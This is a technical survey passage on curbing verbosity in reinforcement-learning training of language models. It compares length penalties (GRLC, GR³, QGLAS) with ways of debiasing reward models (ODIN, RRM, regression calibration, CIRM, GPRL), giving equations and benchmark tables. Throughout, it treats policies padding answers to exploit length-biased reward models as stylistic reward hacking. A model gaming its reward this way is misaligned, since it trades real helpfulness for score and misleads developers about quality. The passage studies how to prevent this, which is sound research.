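This term ignores quality, so a bad short answer gains as much as an equally short good one. The quality gate applies only to two extra bonuses. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile (the top four of 16, unless there are ties), and the response with the shortest final answer gets another 0.5 on the same condition. If length and quality were unrelated, each bonus would be awarded in about a quarter of groups, and less often if longer answers tended to score higher.

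NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. There is no matching run with only one of the two terms, so the gated bonus may have contributed little. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses both terms and credits them with preventing rapid growth in token use, also without separating their effects.

### Answers that grew again

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) describes a small model for voice assistants and game characters, which need brief replies. Its developers saw both the reasoning and the final answers grow considerably longer during reinforcement learning. Because the reward model takes the final answers as input, this growth could well include reward hacking.

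They responded by strengthening the group-relative length penalties on both parts. They also switched off overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the update, in the training tasks that didn't use the generative reward model. Without the filter, an answer cut off at the token limit usually counts as a failure, so training discourages it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a 12,000-token limit without the filter encouraged shorter responses in chat training.

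These changes controlled verbosity, but the developers got better accuracy by tightening and loosening them in cycles during training. They give no figures comparing the cycles with a constant penalty. Perhaps the policy finds useful longer answers while the penalty is loose, then drops the padding when the penalty tightens. Answers in the GR³ chat run also grew before they shrank, although that penalty was constant.

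The finished model scored higher on average than Gemma-4-E4B-it, the model it started from, and used fewer tokens. On an internal test that averages answer quality and conciseness, its score rose from 80.0 to 82.5. Its score on EQ-Bench, which tests empathy and social reasoning, fell from 41.2 to 39.4. Training also taught the model to use tools and follow instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of length control.

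### How a bonus for one answer changes the others

Weng and colleagues object to putting any length term inside the reward. Suppose a developer adds an amount δ_i to the reward of each answer. The advantage becomes

$$A_i'=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)+(\delta_i-\bar\delta)}{\sigma_{r+\delta}}$$

Here δ̄ is the average adjustment in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the adjusted rewards. An answer with δ_i = 0 receives no adjustment, but its reward relative to the group mean still changes by −δ̄. If δ̄ is positive and the answer was above the mean by less than δ̄, its advantage turns negative.

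The invented group below shows this. The advantages are rewards minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | After adding 0.15 to answer 2's reward | Under GR³ with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.76 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.70 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
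| 4 | 300 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.54 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The bonus for answer 2 raises the group mean by 0.03, which makes answer 3's advantage negative. GR³ multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with length. It also makes answer 3's advantage negative, and it ranks answer 3 below answer 4, although answer 4 scored 0.10 lower for quality.

This indirect effect is small in GRLC. Its main adjustments average zero, and a gated bonus of 0.5 for one answer in 16 raises the mean by 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. GRLC can still reverse signs directly, because its ungated term changes the reward of almost every answer.

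The same algebra applies to the opposite gate, which penalizes length only in weaker answers. In one run described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), only responses at or below the group's mean reward could lose reward for length, up to 0.25 once they passed 32,768 tokens. This rule spares good long answers, but the penalties lower the group mean, so training could reinforce a shorter answer that was slightly below average before the penalties.

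### How often do the signs reverse?

To measure this, Weng and colleagues applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to groups of answers saved during training. They then replaced the graded scores with zeros and ones in four ways, for example by giving 1 to the top half of each group, and applied GR³ again to the same answers.

| Source of the reward | Signs reversed, graded scores | Signs reversed, scores of 0 or 1 |
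|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Language model with a list of criteria | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Language model giving an overall score | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

The nearly fortyfold difference explains why a method can seem safe in mathematics and cause trouble in chat, but much of it comes from converting scores to zeros and ones. This stretches a gap of 0.02 around the cut-off into a gap of 1, which a length factor can rarely overcome. A change from +0.001 to −0.001 also counts as a full reversal, even though it would hardly affect training. The learned reward model, which supplied the reward in the main comparison, had the lowest rate of the three.

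To test whether the reversals do harm, the researchers also removed them during training in three ways. Unmodified GR³ kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without length control. Setting every reversed advantage to zero raised this to 86.8%. Restoring the original sign but keeping GR³'s magnitude gave 83.6%, and restoring the whole original advantage gave 80.0%. All four policies wrote roughly the same amount.

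Reversals therefore seem to explain part of GR³'s loss, but the evidence is weak. Restoring the original advantages helped less than deleting them, when it should have helped at least as much if reversals were the main cause. The best of three unmodified GR³ runs with different random seeds also kept about 80.5% on the same scale, as much as the run with fully restored advantages.

### QGLAS, step by step

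Weng and colleagues propose an alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It adds the length term after computing the advantages, so a bonus for one answer can't change another answer's advantage.

It first computes each answer's advantage from the quality score alone. The answers with a positive advantage form a set P, and their average length, L_ref, becomes the standard for brevity. Each answer in P then gets a number between 0 and 1 for how far it falls below that standard:

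$$h_i=\frac{1}{c}\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}}-L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right),\,c\right)$$

With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a good answer that is 10% shorter than L_ref gets 0.2, and one that is half as long as L_ref gets 1. An answer gets zero if it has a negative advantage or is not shorter than L_ref.

Next comes the strength of the bonus for the whole group:

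$$\lambda=s_{\text{all}}\left[\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\left(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right]$$

Here s_all is the gap between the group's best reward and its lower quartile, and s_+ is the gap between the best and worst rewards in P. The ratio s_+/s_all can't exceed 1, because the method caps it there. The main runs used β_min = 0.3 and β_max = 0.6. If the good answers are nearly tied, λ approaches 0.6 × s_all, and if their scores are far apart, it falls towards 0.3 × s_all. The final advantage is

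$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda h_i$$

If the training algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, QGLAS divides λ by it too.

In the five-answer example, answers 1, 2 and 3 have positive advantages and average 600 tokens. Answer 2 is a third shorter than this average, so its h is 0.67. The best reward is 0.80 and the lower quartile is 0.60, so s_all is 0.20. The rewards in P run from 0.70 to 0.80, so s_+ is 0.10 and λ is 0.20 × 0.45, or 0.09. Answer 2 therefore gets a bonus of 0.06, which raises its advantage from 0.08 to 0.14, just above answer 1's 0.12. The other four advantages do not change.

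Brevity can thus change the order of good answers, but in practice it did so mainly when the answers were nearly tied. In the runs with the learned reward model, QGLAS reversed the order of 12.3% of the good-answer pairs in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps in advantage, and none in the fifth with the largest gaps.

QGLAS never penalises a long answer, but reinforcing short answers more strongly still shifts the policy towards them. In the simple stopping model used earlier, an answer's pull towards stopping sooner is proportional to A_i(1 − L_i/L̄), where L̄ is the group's average length. With the quality scores alone, the total for this group is −0.080, which favours longer answers. On this one group, QGLAS's bonus for answer 2 changes the total to −0.068, which only slows the growth in length, while GR³ changes it to +0.012, which shortens answers slightly. If all the good answers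 are longer than average, the bonus may go to one of them and push the policy towards writing more.

### What if the quality score is biased?

QGLAS relies on the reward model to identify correctly which answers to reinforce. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this and regard a faulty quality reward as a separate problem, but in stylistic reward hacking the quality reward is faulty.

In the earlier example of four answers, the reward model added 0.001 per token. The best answer had 200 tokens and an advantage of zero, and only the 400-token answer had a positive advantage. QGLAS would change nothing here, because it would have only one good answer and no others to compare its length with. GR³ with α = 0.3 would give the 200-token answer an advantage of +0.04 and the worst answer, which had 500 tokens, an advantage of −0.04. GR³ would correct some of the reward model's error by changing the scores.

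Groups with only one good answer are rare when the policy writes 16 answers per prompt. With the learned reward model, they made up 0.1% of groups, and the average group had about eight good answers. Even in a larger group, though, QGLAS gives a concise, helpful answer no bonus if the reward model scores it below average because of a bias towards length. A sign reversal may help when the quality score was wrong, although it does harm when the score was right.

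### The three methods at similar lengths

Weng and colleagues trained policies with each method and compared settings that cut total length by about 32% relative to a quality-only run. They averaged scores over the three benchmarks from their quality-only runs: IFBench, and the hard prompts and creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2. The share of the gain kept is

$$\text{share kept}=100\cdot\frac{\text{score with length control}-\text{score before training}}{\text{score of quality-only run}-\text{score before training}}$$

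| Policy | Method | Average score | Average tokens | Length cut | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 | – | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 32.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 31.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 32.4% | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Quality only | 60.30 | 7,199 | – | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | GR³ | 55.14 | 4,780 | 33.6% | 70.2% |
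| GLM-4.7-Flash | GRLC | 54.80 | 4,935 | 31.5% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | QGLAS | 60.03 | 4,904 | 31.9% | 98.4% |

QGLAS also had the highest score of the three methods on every benchmark. With Qwen3-4B, it beat both other methods in each of three training runs with different seeds, by 2.0 to 4.2 points on average. In direct comparisons on Arena-Hard, where 50 means no preference, QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR³ and 55.1 against GRLC on hard prompts, and 65.9 against GR³ and 70.1 against GRLC on creative writing. The ranking was the same with a second judge, a large Qwen model, and when scores were corrected for length. The GLM results come from one training run per method.

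The combined percentage mostly reflects creative writing, which supplied about nine tenths of Qwen3-4B's net gain. On hard prompts, QGLAS kept 88% of the gain and GRLC kept 83%, while GR³ kept only 27%. On creative writing, GR³ kept more than GRLC, 91% to 82%. QGLAS's combined figure is 102% because it scored higher than the quality-only run on creative writing and only slightly lower on the other two benchmarks.

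Preserving signs doesn't stop heavy shortening from reducing the gain. When Weng and colleagues doubled the strength of QGLAS, it shortened Qwen3-4B's output by 46% and kept only 74.1% of the gain. The three methods were closer at much milder settings, where GR³ and GRLC each kept about 94% of the gain while cutting length by 16–17%, and QGLAS kept 111% while cutting it by 14%.

These lengths again include the reasoning, so a policy could have shortened mainly the reasoning and left the visible answers nearly as wordy as before.

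### Which parts of QGLAS matter?

To find out, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, or held it fixed, and retrained Qwen3-4B. When they removed a rule, they also adjusted the strength so that responses were about as long as under full QGLAS.

| Version of QGLAS | Length cut | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32.4% | 102.0% |
| Bonus added to the reward instead of the advantage | 32.5% | 87.9% |
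| Brevity also rewarded in below-average answers | 33.5% | 74.6% |
| Long good answers penalised as well | 33.9% | 83.4% |
| All three changes together | 31.2% | 60.0% |
| Same bonus strength for every group | 30.2% | 82.0% |
| Gap among good answers (s_+) fixed | 29.8% | 88.9% |
| Overall gap (s_all) fixed | 29.6% | 84.7% |

Dropping the quality gate did the most damage of any single change. This is the best evidence that developers should reward brevity only in good answers, and it matters more here than the indirect shift in the group mean. Moving the bonus into the reward made the result about 14 percentage points worse, although it reversed only 0.99% of signs when the researchers applied it to saved groups.

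The strength of the bonus also matters. A fixed strength preserves the sign of every advantage, yet it kept only 82.0% of the gain, less than GR³ kept after the researchers zeroed its reversed advantages. The three ordinary QGLAS runs ranged from about 98% to 107%, so gaps of a few points between versions could be due to chance.

QGLAS also worked with two other rewards using the same settings. It cut length by 28.2% when a language model checked a list of criteria and by 29.0% when a language model gave one overall score, keeping 99.4% of the gain in both cases. These tests compared QGLAS only with training on quality alone. A GR³ run with the list of criteria would have been especially useful, because that reward produced the most sign reversals.

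### Why did GR³ look free of cost before?

Li and colleagues describe GR³ as lossless, and in their chat runs it matched or beat plain GRPO while using 42–57% fewer tokens. Weng and colleagues cut length by less but lost about a quarter or more of the gain. Differences between the two set-ups could explain the conflicting results.

| | Li and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with reasoning |
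| Algorithm | GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | GSPO, without the division |
| GR³ strength α | 0.00133 | 0.3 |
| Reference score in the sigmoid | A particular answer's | The group's median, with the difference halved |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| Training steps | 400 | 1,000 |
| Length after quality-only training | 100–170% above the start | About 10% above the start |
| Length after GR³ | From 2% below to 21% above the start | About 26% below the start |
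| Tests | Arena-Hard, length-controlled AlpacaEval | IFBench, Arena-Hard v2 |

The most important difference between the studies is probably how the final answer lengths compare with those before training. In the first study, plain GRPO had doubled the length of answers, so GR³ could remove half the tokens and leave a policy that wrote about as much as before training. In the second, quality-only training had added little length, so cutting a third of the output took answers well below their starting length and may have removed reasoning that the model needed. The two results can both be right, because GR³ may prevent growth with almost no loss of quality and still be a poor way to make a policy briefer than it was before training.

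The comparison also exposes a weakness in Li and colleagues' rule, which is to choose the largest α that preserves a typical best answer's advantage in almost all groups. This evidently doesn't protect the other good answers. In the second study, every value up to 0.6 met the rule's condition at the 99.9% level, so the rule would have selected 0.6 or higher, and at 0.6 GR³ kept only 45.4% of Qwen3-4B's gain.

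GRLC's settings also differed. Weng and colleagues used a strength of 0.2 with rewards between 0 and 1, which is stronger relative to the scale than NVIDIA's 0.5 with helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. They also counted a response that never finished its reasoning as having a zero-token answer. Such a response gets full credit for a short answer and makes the lengths of the finished answers look more alike, which may have weakened GRLC's control over those lengths.

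Each favourable result comes from the team behind the method. Li and colleagues ran the tests that GR³ won, Weng and colleagues ran those that QGLAS won, and NVIDIA reported GRLC's 30% reduction. Weng and colleagues tried several strengths of each rival method and used the same seeds for all methods, which makes an unfair choice of settings less likely. But they alone decided how to adapt GR³ and GRLC to reasoning models and a different training algorithm.

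## Can the reward model itself be made indifferent to length and style?

Developers can weaken a reward model's preference for length, but the published corrections tend to remove too little or too much of it. Most of the tests used easier forms of training than GRPO. In the strongest GRPO result, researchers replaced the single reward score with several, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9 to 56.5, but the baseline run had no length control.

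Correcting the reward is attractive because a length penalty lowers the score for every extra token, useful or not. An unbiased reward model would raise the score for useful detail but not for padding.

### Two heads, one thrown away

A reward model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained one with two heads, whose scores together predict which answer people preferred:

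$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_w)+r_L(y_w)-r_Q(y_l)-r_L(y_l)\big)$$

Here r_Q is the quality score, r_L is the length score, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. A second loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L)$$

ρ is the correlation between score and length L across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score tracks length perfectly and the quality score has no correlation with it. A third term pushes the two heads' weights towards being orthogonal, so that they draw on different parts of the representation. In reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone.

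The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, and accuracy on held-out preferences dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But this correlation pools answers to many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The length loss handles preferred and rejected answers in separate batches, so it never compares the two answers in a pair.

Much of the length bias within pairs seems to remain. The corrected model agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% when they preferred the shorter one. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The corrected model therefore chose it in about 73%, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

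The correction still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method that compares each answer's reward with the reward for the policy's most predictable answer. Since a judge's score can rise with length, they compared policies whose answers were about equally long. Among policies averaging at least 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated those trained with ODIN above the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when training with the ordinary model included a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts in each group and also preferred the ODIN policies to length-penalised ones. All these policies averaged fewer than 300 tokens per answer, so the experiment can't show whether the correction would work for answers of 2,000 tokens.

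### Pairs in which style predicts nothing

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) changes the training data instead of the network. Suppose a dataset contains two answers about descaling a kettle, and raters preferred the long one with bullet points. *RRM* also pairs the kettle question with answers to other questions. Both kettle answers, even the rejected short one, are labeled better than a long bulleted answer about tax returns because they are on topic. For the kettle question, an answer about tax returns and one about tomatoes are labeled a tie, whatever their style.

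Each original pair yields 14 of these extra comparisons. Many are too easy to teach the model anything, so the researchers sampled half of them at random and kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from about 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

The developer doesn't have to know which features cause trouble. To test this, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the same opening to some of a policy's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained on the extra comparisons picked answers with that opening less often than the ordinary model did.

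Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim to prove that their extra comparisons remove the influence of style entirely, but that conclusion seems too strong. A reward model could satisfy every added comparison by first checking whether an answer is on topic, then preferring the longer of two on-topic answers. The method encourages the reward model to use content, but it can't guarantee that the model ignores length when scoring a GRPO group, where nearly all the answers are on topic.

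To test the effect on a chat model, the researchers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new answers during training. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst.

| Reward model used to select answers | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average characters |
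|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |

RRM's improvement over the ordinary reward model is large, but much of it may come from avoiding harm to the policy. Umer and colleagues give a published length-controlled score of 51.1 for the untrained Gemma model, and Shinoda and colleagues measured 48.4. If either figure applies here, RRM raised the score by only a few points, while the ordinary reward model made the policy much worse.

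With the new training data, RewardBench accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The ties contributed little, since the length-controlled win rate was still 51.7 without them.

A later method, Crome, adds a different kind of synthetic data. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), it uses a causal graph to separate features that determine quality from those that merely accompany it, and to guide both the new answers and their labels. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening the influence of relevant ones.

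### Subtracting the length trend afterwards

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(L)$$

To estimate b, they fit a smooth curve of score against length to many scored answers. The curve's value at each length comes from a linear regression that gives answers of similar length the most weight. Subtracting the curve from the scores leaves an estimate of q. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. The same procedure works for other measurable features, such as markdown.

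The correction raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to select answers for DPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

They also assume that length carries no information about quality, so any trend in the scores must be bias. Shinoda and colleagues later tested what can happen when length does carry some information, comparing regression against a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character on RM-Bench. In that benchmark, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones.

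| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM | Regression on length | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

Regression made GRM nearly neutral, but it reversed FsfairX's bias. The corrected FsfairX was much more accurate when the right answer was the plain one, and its average accuracy hardly changed. On pairs of answers from a policy, it scored the longer one higher 42% of the time, down from 63% before the correction. A policy trained on the corrected scores could learn to leave out useful detail.

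### What regression can't tell apart

The earlier example of four answers shows the limit of fitting the regression inside each GRPO group, which may seem better because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. In that example, the reward model adds 0.001 per token to the true quality, and a developer who sees only rewards and lengths fits a straight line to them.

| Length in tokens | True quality | Reward | Reward after regression | Reward minus the true bonus |
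|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0 |

The fitted slope is only 0.0002 per token, a fifth of the true bonus. After the correction, the 400-token answer still ranks above the best answer, which has 200 tokens. The best answer now scores higher than the worst, which had received the same reward, but only by 0.06, while the true gap is 0.3.

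The slope is too small because quality falls with length in this group. In general, the regression finds

$$\hat b=b+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,L)}{\sigma_L^2}$$

where q is true quality and σ_L is the standard deviation of length. Here the true bonus is 0.001 and the quality term is −0.0008. The two partly cancel, and nothing in the rewards or lengths reveals how much each contributed. If longer answers were better, the regression would make the opposite mistake and remove credit for useful detail.

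The linear fit also removes any correlation between the corrected rewards and length within the group, so this group would not push the policy towards longer or shorter answers. A reward for true quality would push it towards shorter ones. The correction therefore stops the bias from lengthening answers, but also removes a legitimate reason to shorten them.

Regression works best when the answers in a group are equally good, because the quality term is then zero, the fitted slope equals the bias, and the correction removes all of it. These are also the groups in which GRPO's normalisation would otherwise turn a tiny length bonus into full-sized advantages. But with only eight answers, chance differences in quality can easily distort the slope. A regression over thousands of answers would be less noisy, but it would mix differences between prompts with the within-group differences that GRPO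 uses.

### Silencing the neurons that track style

Shinoda and colleagues correct the reward model by changing the activity of some of its neurons. They use 500 RewardBench examples to look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five surface features, such as length or bold text. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples, so the neuron contributes the same value for a long answer as for a short one.

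The method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. It needs no retraining, but the developer has to name the features in advance and choose how many neurons to fix for each.

CIRM didn't make the reward models much less sensitive to length. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%. When FsfairX selected answers for training, it picked the longer one in 63% of pairs with or without CIRM. Other neurons may hold the same information about length, and some of the neurons that track length may also carry information about quality.

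The researchers then used DPO to train policies on answers selected with each correction. These are the AlpacaEval results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 |
| GRM | Regression on length | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 |
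| GRM | CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX | Regression on length | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 |

The simple penalty had the highest length-controlled win rate with both reward models, and also when the researchers trained Gemma-2-9b-it. But it lowered the uncorrected win rate every time. Shinoda and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty suppresses longer answers too much. That may be right, but the judge's bias toward longer answers would produce the same drop.

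CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, with almost no change in length, so its benefit must come from something other than shorter responses. The researchers caution that the method may not generalise beyond the five chosen features, and that tuning it on a small sample risks overfitting.

All of these results come from DPO, which is an easier test than GRPO because the reward model only ranks answers that the starting policy wrote. In GRPO, it also has to score whatever the policy learns to write later, including answers far longer than any in the groups sampled at the start of training.

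### Several scores instead of one

Umer and colleagues tested a different kind of reward in GRPO-style training. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), uses a preference model that represents each answer as six numbers, v, arranged in three pairs. Each pair serves as one dimension of preference. In dimension l, the score of answer i against answer j is

$$s_l(i,j)=v_i^{(2l)}v_j^{(2l-1)}-v_i^{(2l-1)}v_j^{(2l)}$$

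A positive score means answer i wins in that dimension, and swapping the answers reverses the sign. Unlike a single reward, these comparisons can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers describe their three dimensions roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

GPRL averages each answer's scores against the other answers in its group to get ŝ_{l,i}. It then standardises each dimension separately and adds the results:

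$$A_i=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l\,\frac{\hat s_{l,i}-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

k is the number of dimensions, μ_l and σ_l are the group's mean and standard deviation in dimension l, and λ_l is that dimension's weight. The paper describes weights that depend on the prompt, but its list of settings gives every dimension a weight of 1. The policy update is otherwise the same as in GRPO.

Suppose padding raises an answer's standardised score by 2 in one dimension and lowers it by 1.2 in each of the other two. With equal weights, the answer's advantage falls by 0.4. If the padding lowers the other two scores by only 0.8 each, the advantage rises by 0.4. GPRL therefore discourages padding only if the scores in the other dimensions reflect enough of the harm.

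Standardising each dimension separately stops one with large raw scores from dominating the others. But as in ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences when a group's answers score almost the same on a dimension. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method will amplify any bias already in the preference model.

### A monitor for one-sided progress

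GPRL also tracks how much each dimension contributes to the variation among answers. If α_l is dimension l's share of the total variance, the monitor compares the current shares with those at the start of training:

$$D(t)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

When D rises above 0.2, the controller lowers the weight of dimensions whose share has grown and raises the weight of those whose share has shrunk. It also increases the KL penalty by half at each adjustment, up to a limit. The weights and the penalty gradually return to normal once D falls. For example, if three dimensions began with equal shares and one grew while the other two shrank equally, the controller would start adjusting when the growing dimension reached nearly two thirds of the total variance.

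The starting shares are the baseline for healthy training, so the monitor can't detect a length bias present from the start. It could also give a false reading once a policy has fully learned to pad. If every answer in a group is long, the answers may vary little in verbosity, and the controller could respond by giving that dimension more weight.

### How much did each part help?

All the policies below started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their reward models had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference data. The lengths are probably in characters.

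| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a single score | 41.9 | 1,893 |
| GPRL, full method | 56.5 | 1,600 |
| GPRL with one dimension | 44.2 | 1,738 |
| GPRL with two dimensions | 51.9 | 1,671 |
| GPRL with six dimensions | 55.7 | 1,648 |
| GPRL with one normalisation for all dimensions | 52.3 | 2,104 |
| GPRL with the monitor off | 52.8 | 1,742 |
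| GPRL with a monitor threshold of 0.05 | 52.4 | 1,538 |

Most of the gain came from having several dimensions. With only one, GPRL is equivalent to GRPO with a different scalar reward, and it scored 2.3 points above ordinary GRPO. Using a single normalisation for all three dimensions made answers almost a third longer and lowered the score by about four points. Umer and colleagues explain that the dimension with the largest raw scores then dominates, so answers get longer if that dimension favours length.

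The monitor's contribution is less certain. The policy trained without it peaked at 55.9 after the second pass through the prompts and then declined. The monitored policy scored 54.0 after the second pass and stayed between 56.5 and 56.8 from the third to the fifth. Stopping the unmonitored run at its peak would therefore have given a score less than one point below the monitored policy's.

The reported drift doesn't explain the difference well either. The unmonitored run ended its third pass at D = 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.2, yet the monitored policy was already 3.7 points ahead. Even a threshold of 0.4 gave a score of 55.6. Perhaps D briefly rose above these thresholds earlier in training. If it didn't, some of the apparent benefit is variation between runs.

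GPRL also improved other models. Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4 to 63.8, while its answers shrank from about 3,100 characters to 2,186. The 512-token training limit could account for much of the shortening, because a 3,100-character answer would usually exceed it.

Umer and colleagues list several limitations. They used one preference dataset and one set of training prompts, so three dimensions may not be the best choice for other datasets or prompts. GPRL can't recover an aspect of quality that the preference model fails to represent. They also haven't proved that the controller will converge, and poor settings could make it oscillate. The scores come from an AI judge. None of the GRPO runs they compare with GPRL used a length penalty or a length-corrected reward, so how GPRL compares with those simpler remedies is unknown.

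### Correct the reward or penalise length?

| Method | What it aims to remove | What the developer needs | How the tests trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Correlation between score and length | Preference data and the length of each answer | PPO, ReMax |
| RRM | Style that predicts preference whatever the prompt | Preference data covering many prompts | DPO |
| Regression on scores | The average trend of score with length | Many scored answers, and quality unrelated to length | DPO |
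| CIRM | Neuron activity that tracks listed features | A list of features and access to the network | DPO |
| GPRL | Dominance by one dimension of preference | A preference model with several useful dimensions | GRPO-style |
| Length penalty | The incentive to write more, whatever its source | A suitable strength | PPO, GRPO, DPO |

A length penalty doesn't require diagnosing the reward model, and it can limit growth in response length even if the model's bias changes during training. But it does little about compliments or bold type. RRM, CIRM and GPRL can in principle reduce the reward for these as well as for length.

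Even a perfect correction wouldn't make a policy concise, because a length-neutral reward gives the same score to a 200-token answer and a 500-token answer that are equally good apart from their length. Many users would prefer the shorter one, and a small length penalty can build that preference into the reward. The penalty can also offset bias left by an imperfect correction, which GRPO can magnify when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of near-equal answers.

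Few experiments combine a correction with a penalty. Chen and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues compared the two as alternatives. Huang and colleagues did combine them, subtracting a penalty proportional to length and then applying their regression. In that order, the penalty should have no effect. A local linear fit follows any straight line exactly, so the regression fits the penalty as part of the length trend and removes it. In the four-answer example, the corrected ranking and gaps are the same with or without the penalty. A developer who wants both would need to apply the correction first and the penalty afterwards.

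The GR³ chat runs are indirect evidence that the two can complement each other. Their reward model was among the least style-biased on RM-Bench, though it hadn't been corrected specifically for length. Adding a very weak penalty still prevented most of the growth in length without lowering the scores.
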